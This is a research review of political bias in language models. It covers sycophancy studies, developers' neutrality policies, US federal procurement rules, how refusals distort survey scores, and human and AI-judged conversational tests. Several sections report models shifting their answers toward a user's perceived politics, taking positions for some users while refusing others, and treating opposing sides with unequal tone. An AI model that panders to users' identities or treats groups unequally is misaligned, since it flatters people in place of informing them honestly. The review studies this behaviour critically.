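In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested separately how 13 models respond to a user's political identity, such as being conservative, and to a user's opinion, such as opposing a particular regulation. Each model commented on 450 short news items about policy. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the news, both or neither. Three models, two of them also among the 13 tested, then rated each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

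All 13 models shifted toward the politics of the group described, even when the user gave no opinion. The table covers four models that reacted very differently, and gives the difference between each model's average comments for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

| Model | Only the user's group given | Only the user's opinion given |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.4 | among the lowest |
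| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means that it moved away from the opinion a user expressed. Across the 13 models, sensitivity to a user's group and sensitivity to a user's opinion had a rank correlation of −0.76, so the models most affected by one tended to be least affected by the other. A test that measures only one kind of sensitivity could badly misjudge how sycophantic a model is.

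When the prompt gave both the user's group and their opinion, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, well below the 6.6 to 10.5 points expected from adding the separate effects. The group sometimes outweighed the opinion. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning view, the comments of Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. However, the group descriptions came from Pew's profiles and included political information, so they contained a lot of information about what such a user would probably think. The exact sizes of the shifts are also uncertain because the ratings for these combined prompts correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

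Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 debates between four open models and simulated users for *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. The models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', even when both defended the same position. For instance, both might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it expands the state. The difference also appeared when both users took part in the same conversation, so a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking can't fully explain it. The models may be responding to the kind of reason given as much as to the person giving it.

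### Age, education and other traits

Traits such as age and education have much smaller effects than stated politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put short user biographies before 116 questions based on American, British and Australian election surveys. The biographies combined five traits in 2,700 ways. The table shows how far each trait moved the answers on a five-point scale. Positive numbers are shifts toward the side that liberal users' biographies favoured. The baselines are a politically neutral user for politics, a 40-year-old for age, and someone with secondary education for education.

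| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Largest age effect, either direction | Largest education effect, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | −0.24 | +0.59 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.63 | +0.52 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.57 | +0.90 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.61 | +0.51 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | +0.71 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | −0.60 | +0.87 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
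| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.16 | +0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.17 | +0.51 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Gender and race mattered somewhat more in some models. Describing the user as non-binary instead of as a man moved Command A's answers by 0.28, but Claude Haiku 5.5's by only 0.03. These figures may understate what a model would infer from age or education alone, since two-thirds of the biographies also called the user liberal or conservative.

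Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the two closed models in the table, adapted to users' politics, but less than the six open models did. Haiku refused 17.9% of the biography prompts on the first attempt. The effect of ideology remained when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only questions that a model had answered for users of every ideology.

In six of the eight models, a liberal biography had a larger effect than a conservative one, the reverse of Törnberg and Schimmel's result. The different baselines may explain this. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured effects relative to a user with a neutral biography, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel measured them relative to no description of the user. If a neutral biography already moves a model somewhat to the right, the model has more room to move left for a liberal user.

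Users can also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions. On multiple-choice questions, the swap moved GPT-6 Luna to the opposite side of the issue 20.9% of the time, but Claude Haiku 5.5 less than 1% of the time. Loaded terms can change what a question means, so not all of these shifts are reactions to the user's apparent politics.

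Two other studies suggest that results from one way of describing a user may not generalise to others. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared names, explicit statements and conversation history as signals of age, gender or race, and found that highly explicit statements had stronger effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other signals, including dialect. Tests that state a user's party outright may likewise overstate how much models adapt to hints in ordinary conversation.

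### When users don't state their politics

Effects were smaller in a study of people's own chat histories. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, then rated how well political explanations reflected their views. Some of the explanations drew on their chat histories. These matched the students' views more closely than the others only when the model could infer those views correctly, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of the participants at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

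Longer political conversations can reveal more about a user's views. In *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of the conversations, most strongly for users with extreme views. But the simulated users were acting out political personas, so they probably gave more hints than most people do.

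### Whose opinions does a model reflect, then?

Some models have no single partisan lean, because their answers depend on who seems to be asking. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to Democrats on 85–93% of the divisive questions when a progressive asked and on 14–15% when a conservative did. With equal numbers of such users, these models would average 50–54% and show almost no overall lean. The model that moved least for the conservative, which was closer to Democrats on 43% of the questions, would average 64–68% and still lean toward Democrats.

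The default score is still meaningful, but it measures how the model answers survey-style questions when the user reveals nothing about their politics. A conservative who mentions being a Republican may get answers that resemble those of other Republicans, so a single score for "the model's opinions" would misdescribe the answers that person gets.

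## Have newer versions and developers' neutrality policies changed the results?

Newer versions of some chatbots answer political questions less readily than older ones, but there is much less evidence that their political lean has changed. Most chatbots that do answer still lean left. Studies of successive versions have conflicting results on whether the lean is growing or shrinking, and none of them separates the effect of a neutrality policy from the effects of other changes between versions.

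### What the developers' policies are

Anthropic has trained Claude for political balance since early 2024, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company writes short descriptions of the character it wants, called traits, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides.

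Anthropic also uses the system prompt of its own chatbot, Claude.ai, to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Customers who reach Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software query a model, don't have to follow these standards.

OpenAI's rule is that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five ways a model can break this rule: presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one of several legitimate views, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and declining a political question without a valid reason.

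When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted to remove bias from its own. xAI's most visible intervention came from its founder, Elon Musk. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts that in July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead.

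Surveys are poorly suited to testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Both companies want their models to avoid giving the kind of personal opinion that survey questions ask for, and OpenAI also counts an unjustified refusal as bias. A description of the main views would satisfy both policies, but surveys don't offer that option. A successful policy might therefore show up in survey results mainly as missing answers, while the answers researchers manage to extract lean as far left as before.

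### What the US government requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas it targets.

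The order covers only what the government buys. Vendors can be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The ban on intentional judgements doesn't clearly cover a lean picked up from pre-training data, where OLMo 3's lean seems to have begun.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy, for example, issued its own guidance in May.

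OMB's memo requires agencies to request an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for bias test results. But the memo doesn't specify a test for all models or set a passing score, so it doesn't produce official results that researchers could compare with the survey findings.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, changed its proposed rules during 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it outright.

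GSA issued the final clause on September 28. It took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The final version drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the one remaining obligation as using reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

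Most of the seven models in the two Pew reruns are too old to show any effect of these rules. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the executive order, GPT-5 by about two weeks, and both came out before OMB's guidance.

### Seven chatbots and two quizzes

In 2025, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, looked directly for signs that chatbots had changed under political pressure. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok, along with two chatbots from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. They used the Political Compass Test and Pew's Political Typology quiz, which has 16 questions by Brookings' count. The quiz's types range from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

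The researchers entered each question in a new chat window, asked for a sense of the chatbot's preferences, and told it to choose one of the listed options. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They collected three answers to each question and kept the most common one, or the middle one if all three differed. They used the wording from a 2024 study by David Rozado, which let them compare their results with his.

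Most of the mainstream chatbots answered after one or two reminders, and those that answered still leaned left. The exception was Grok, which had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass Test, though Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

Gemini refused to answer every time, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, always adding context about the debate. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, even after several reminders. Sometimes it picked an option but called the choice arbitrary. Nearly all the chatbots also declined to favour a party when rating Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100 in Pew's quiz. They gave both parties 50 or didn't answer, whereas Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

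The two conservative chatbots show that attempts to change a chatbot's politics can have very different results. Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes, though it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search came out liberal on the Political Compass Test and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz even though it cited almost only conservative outlets, so changing a chatbot's sources evidently doesn't always change its answers. Truth Search runs on the search engine Perplexity, and Brookings found little sign that it had been fine-tuned to be conservative.

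Brookings concludes that chatbots other than Grok had not changed significantly in response to politics in Washington. That seems right for the chatbots that answered, but Gemini gave no answers whose direction could be compared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave few. Claude's willingness to answer had also changed greatly between versions, even if its opinions had not. People would rarely see some of the recorded answers, because few users would persist through five reminders.

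### How refusals distort a score

Refusals can hide a model's lean in survey results even if its opinions haven't changed. Suppose a model answers 100 survey questions and is closer to Democrats on 60 of them. The next version has the same opinions but refuses to answer 40 partisan questions, including 32 on which the old version was closer to Democrats. The new version is then closer to Democrats on 60 − 32 = 28 of the 60 questions it still answers, or 47%, so it seems to lean slightly toward Republicans.

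Counting the refusals as neutral doesn't solve the problem. The new version would have 28 Democratic answers, 32 Republican ones and 40 neutral ones, which still looks like a slight Republican lean. A better method is to compare the two versions only on the 60 questions that both answered. The old version was also closer to Democrats on 28 of those, so the comparison correctly shows no change.

Researchers can also calculate the range of results possible given the refusals. The new version's true share would be 28% if it would have been closer to Republicans on all 40 refused questions, and 68% if it would have been closer to Democrats on all of them.

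*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) put the OpinionQA questions to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them, but the June version answered only 22.1%, or about 330 questions. In a simple comparison of the two versions' scores, the March score would be based mostly on questions the June version didn't answer.

GPT-3.5 kept answering almost every question, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

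Refusals can also depend on who is asking. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in 5% or less of those to anyone else. Google's Gemma refused everyone. When refusals count as neutral, both models average close to the midpoint, even though only Claude's willingness to take a position varied with the user's politics.

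### Did Grok move to the right?

Besides results from the Political Compass Test, Brookings cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July 2025 versions as evidence that Grok moved right that year. Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

The "establishment liberal" result on Pew's quiz suggests that the change didn't affect every topic. More recent results are also mixed. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post test in which Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings study, gave only left-leaning arguments 50% of the time.

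Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, using the same script about abortion and 50 conversations for each type of user. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10. The first three rows of the table include only answers that took a position.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
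| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |
| All users, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 rarely took a position until a user had pressed it twice, and then it mostly agreed with the user. Grok 4.3 took positions earlier. It still sided with conservatives, especially strong ones, but no longer with liberals. The overall average fell by only 0.38, so the average alone doesn't show most of the change.

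This comparison covers only one topic. Every user in the February data has a stated political identity, so the comparison can't show whether Grok's default answer about abortion changed. Timoneda also points out that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training.

### Do later versions lean less to the left?

In one study, later models often lean further left than earlier ones. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write a short essay on each Political Compass statement, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. About 90% of the ratings matched human judgements of whether the essay agreed or disagreed. The table gives economic positions for some of the models when the prompt assigned no role, listing each developer's models from oldest to newest. Negative numbers are left of centre.

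| Developer | Economic position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo −3.0, GPT-4 −0.6, GPT-4o −0.4, GPT-5 mini −6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro −6.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro −1.9, Gemini 2.0 Flash −5.1 |
| Meta | Llama 2 −2.0, Llama 3 −4.6, Llama 4 −6.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 +0.4, Claude 3 Haiku −6.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet +0.4 |

Meta's models fit the trend best, and Llama 4 was the furthest left of the three, even though Meta said it aimed to remove bias. Google's models moved toward the centre and then back to the left. For OpenAI, the trend depends entirely on GPT-5 mini, a small model that the researchers had to run with more randomness than the others.

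Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have identical scores on both the economic and the social scale, which is suspicious for two models released months apart. This is possibly because the test gives a fixed score when most answers are neutral or missing. If so, their apparent centrism would reflect that they tend not to take sides.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for OpenAI's models. It compared about 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to questionnaires of political statements. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still had progressive personality profiles. Both results could be correct, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini are different models and writing an essay is a different task from answering a questionnaire.

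*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions based on real regulatory changes. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged.

More hedging alone could shift a model's average score to the right. Suppose 60% of its answers are left-leaning, 20% neutral and 20% right-leaning. If each left-leaning answer counts as −1, each neutral one as 0 and each right-leaning one as +1, the average is −0.40. If a third of the left-leaning answers become neutral, the average rises to −0.20, even though the model gives no more right-leaning answers than before. A neutrality policy might produce this kind of change.

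Models haven't steadily improved at treating the two sides equally either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistent models are in tone and helpfulness across politically opposed prompts. The table compares a model from around the time of the executive order with the newest one tested from the same developer. Higher scores are better.

| Developer | Model from mid-2025 | Newest model tested |
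|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.5: 57.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 50.5% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% |

Only Anthropic's score rose. Scores also varied widely in between, with GPT-5.2 falling to 43.0% and Grok 4.1 Fast reaching 67.5%. With swings this large, comparing any two versions could easily misrepresent the trend.

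### A chatbot is more than its model

The same model can refuse to answer in one study and show a clear lean in another, because some studies test the chatbot and others test the model alone. A chatbot adds a system prompt to the model, and often filters, web search and other tools. Brookings tested chatbots through their ordinary chat windows. Törnberg and Schimmel queried models without a system prompt, and in their April 2026 rerun Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered and leaned left.

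The system prompt may explain part of this difference. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change Claude's responses, and a test without it measures only the effects of training. The wording of the questions probably matters too. Brookings asked Claude for its preferences, whereas Pew mostly asks about issues. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with its system prompt but mostly asked for help with political tasks, such as writing an essay, the model refused only 3% of the time.

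Researchers' instructions can also create an apparent lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the Washington Post's test on Claude Opus 4.8. With a word limit and a system prompt, Claude gave only left-leaning arguments 38.0% of the time. The figure fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any system prompt. A short answer leaves less room for opposing arguments, so the word limit could make a model look more partisan than it would in ordinary use.

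Chatbots can also change without any announcement. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. On five days in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave the neutral score of zero much more often. Zeros rose from 0.3% to 8.0% of its answers at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14.3% at the other.

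Opus 5 then returned to its usual behaviour. Anthropic's published system prompt for it hadn't changed, and Vasilyev couldn't identify the cause. A researcher who tested it on one of those five days could have mistaken the temporary change for the effect of a new neutrality policy.

Over the whole month, all five configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to those of both Trump administrations. This shows that models whose developers have neutrality policies will make politically one-sided judgements when a prompt requires a score. It isn't clear evidence of a partisan lean, because Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions and the administrations' policies may differ in their effects.

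### Why a change between versions can't be credited to a policy

A new version usually differs from the old one in its size, training data and general training, not just in any political rules. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that a model's size, its release date and the language of the statements affected how far left it leaned, but its origin did not. Larger models leaned further left. If a developer releases a larger model and adds a neutrality policy at the same time, the two effects could cancel out and make a working policy look ineffective.

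Training can also shift a model's political answers by accident, as training on Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers did. Developers change far more than that between versions, so some unintended shift in political answers is likely.

The timing of a policy can also be misleading. Anthropic began training for even-handedness about a year and a half before the executive order, a point on which Fortune had to correct its article, Roytburg's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (2025). The order therefore may not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after it, refused many more political questions than Sonnet 4. Brookings suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards to Sonnet 4.5. Since Brookings tested the chatbot and not the bare model, a new system prompt could also have caused the change, with or without new training.

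The companies' own measurements have the same limitation when they compare versions. OpenAI reports less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, but GPT-5 differs from them in many other ways.

Outsiders can measure the effect of a system prompt if the developer publishes it, as Anthropic does. They can ask the same version of the model the same questions with and without the prompt, and count refusals separately from opinions. Measuring the effect of Anthropic's character training would require two versions of Claude that differ only in that training, which only Anthropic can make.

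## Do models that lean left on surveys also lean left in conversation?

Most models that lean left on surveys also lean left in conversation, but the lean is weaker and depends more on the task. When real political conversations were replayed, AI judges rated most replies neutral, and they rated more of the remaining replies liberal than conservative. Developers prefer open-ended tests because multiple-choice surveys don't resemble ordinary use. But the developers' tests don't compare models with groups of people, so a good score doesn't contradict the survey results.

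### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use and miss bias in longer answers. Its own test, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. In the neutral version about the Mexican border, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

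A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for the five kinds of bias listed earlier, which OpenAI identified from patterns in models' answers. o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, respectively, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the company's earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score is bias. The models' answers were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

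OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those that have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a thousand concerned a disputed political subject, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

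Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.

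In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic gave Claude, Grok and Llama their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, a difference that can affect the scores.

Both companies used their own models as graders. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and paid adviser to Meta, objects to this in *AI's Political Architecture*, arguing that a model may not detect biases it acquired in training. Hall also reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from Americans' ratings of the same text.

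Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such a reply counts as unequal help. Agreement between two AI graders doesn't show that people would agree with either of them.

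### Why even-handedness isn't representativeness

A model can lean left on surveys and still be even-handed in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, yet it was closer to Democrats on most of the Pew questions in Törnberg and Schimmel's rerun. Llama 4 Maverick was the least left-leaning of their six models on the Political Compass Test, but had by far the lowest score for even-handedness. The studies used different system prompts, but the two kinds of test would measure different things even with identical prompts.

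Anthropic's test measures how well a model helps each side, and OpenAI's measures whether an answer is objective by OpenAI's standards. Neither test includes human opinions on the issues. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against gun control would get full marks on Anthropic's test, but its essays wouldn't show whether its opinions were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans, or of graduates or people who left school early. Researchers would need the model's own answers and a survey of those groups to find out.

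### Equal help, unequal tone

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* measures rhetoric and helpfulness separately, because a single score can blur them. Its test asks models for positive and negative writing about each topic in 50 matched pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 then rates how similar the rhetoric is within each pair of replies and how helpful each reply is.

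In one example, a leading model listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
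| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

All six models did much worse on tone. The paper also reran Anthropic's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. GPT-5.5 could therefore be described as 90% even-handed or 38% consistent, depending on the test.

The tone score has no direction, so 38% doesn't show which side GPT-5.5 favoured. The helpfulness score is officially called "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over individual replies, so a model that fully helped one side and gave the other nothing useful would score 50%, the same as a model that partially helped both.

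When the team added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude models, the models' tone became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

### Do Americans see a slant?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge the models' answers instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

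*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. People's average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

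The team ran the survey again in late summer 2025. This time, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and only Gemini had no noticeable left slant. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

An answer can seem slanted without expressing an opinion. Hall acknowledges that a factually correct answer about climate change could strike some readers as partisan. But when even Democrats call an answer left-leaning, Republican distrust of AI can't fully explain the perceived slant.

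In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts and had 7,434 Americans rate models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. They compared approval between people on opposite sides of each issue, such as those who think abortion should be mostly legal and those who think it should be mostly illegal.

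The ordinary replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick got more approval, on average, from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok 4.1's did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most models' replies got more approval from the conservative side.

The team also had GPT-5.4 write replies with one short paragraph for each side. The two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5% on average. If conservatives just disliked text written by AI, they should have rated these replies lower too, so the liberal lean in the ordinary replies probably comes from their content. Of the conversational tests here, this one is the most like the 2023 study because it compares groups of people with opposing views. But it measures their approval of replies, and people can approve of a fair summary that doesn't match their own opinion.

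### The Washington Post's test and its word limit

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put Westwood and colleagues' questions to six models and checked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. For example, it supported abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer healthcare. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

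The instructions limited every answer to 30 words. As described earlier, Claude's answers were less one-sided without that limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* found the same for GPT-5.5 and also tested both models without the Post's fringe questions. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
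| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That restriction seems fair, because the Post's list included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and a "no" from a model doesn't show a liberal lean if most Republicans would also say no.

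But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Two AI judges looked for such preferences and found at least a slight lean to the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre overall, though only 10.5% were solidly left. GPT-5.5 still leans left in ordinary use, but it is much less one-sided than the Post's headline figure suggests.

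The result also suggests that some of the slant Americans perceived in Westwood and colleagues' 2025 survey could have come from the instructions given to the models. Apart from the length, these were the same as the Post's, including requests to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. For GPT-5.5, removing the other instructions lowered the share of one-sided answers more than removing the word limit did. The word "essay" may encourage a model to argue for one side, although the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

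### One study with both surveys and conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues tested models both on surveys and in conversation. On the national election survey described earlier, every model they placed on their scale fell on the Democratic side. They then took 1,019 real political conversations between users and ChatGPT, and put each user's first substantive political question to five newer models. Three AI judges classified ChatGPT's original reply and the five new ones as conservative, neutral or liberal. The table covers the 883 conversations for which all three judges gave valid judgements. The last column is the liberal share minus the conservative share, in percentage points.

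| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original replies) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

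All the models lean left in conversation too, but between 64% and 81% of their replies were neutral. A survey that offers only "support" and "oppose" can't record such replies.

The models' order also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the least liberal models on the survey, but in conversation it was more liberal than Grok or DeepSeek. A survey score therefore seems to predict which way a model leans in conversation better than how far it leans.

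The judgements are rough, with agreement between pairs of judges averaging only 0.38 on Cohen's kappa. Two of the three judges were made by Anthropic and Mistral, whose models were also being judged. The label "conservative" may also be misleading, since about a third of the Grok replies that received it came from prompts for alternate histories about Nazi Germany, which reveal little about American party politics.

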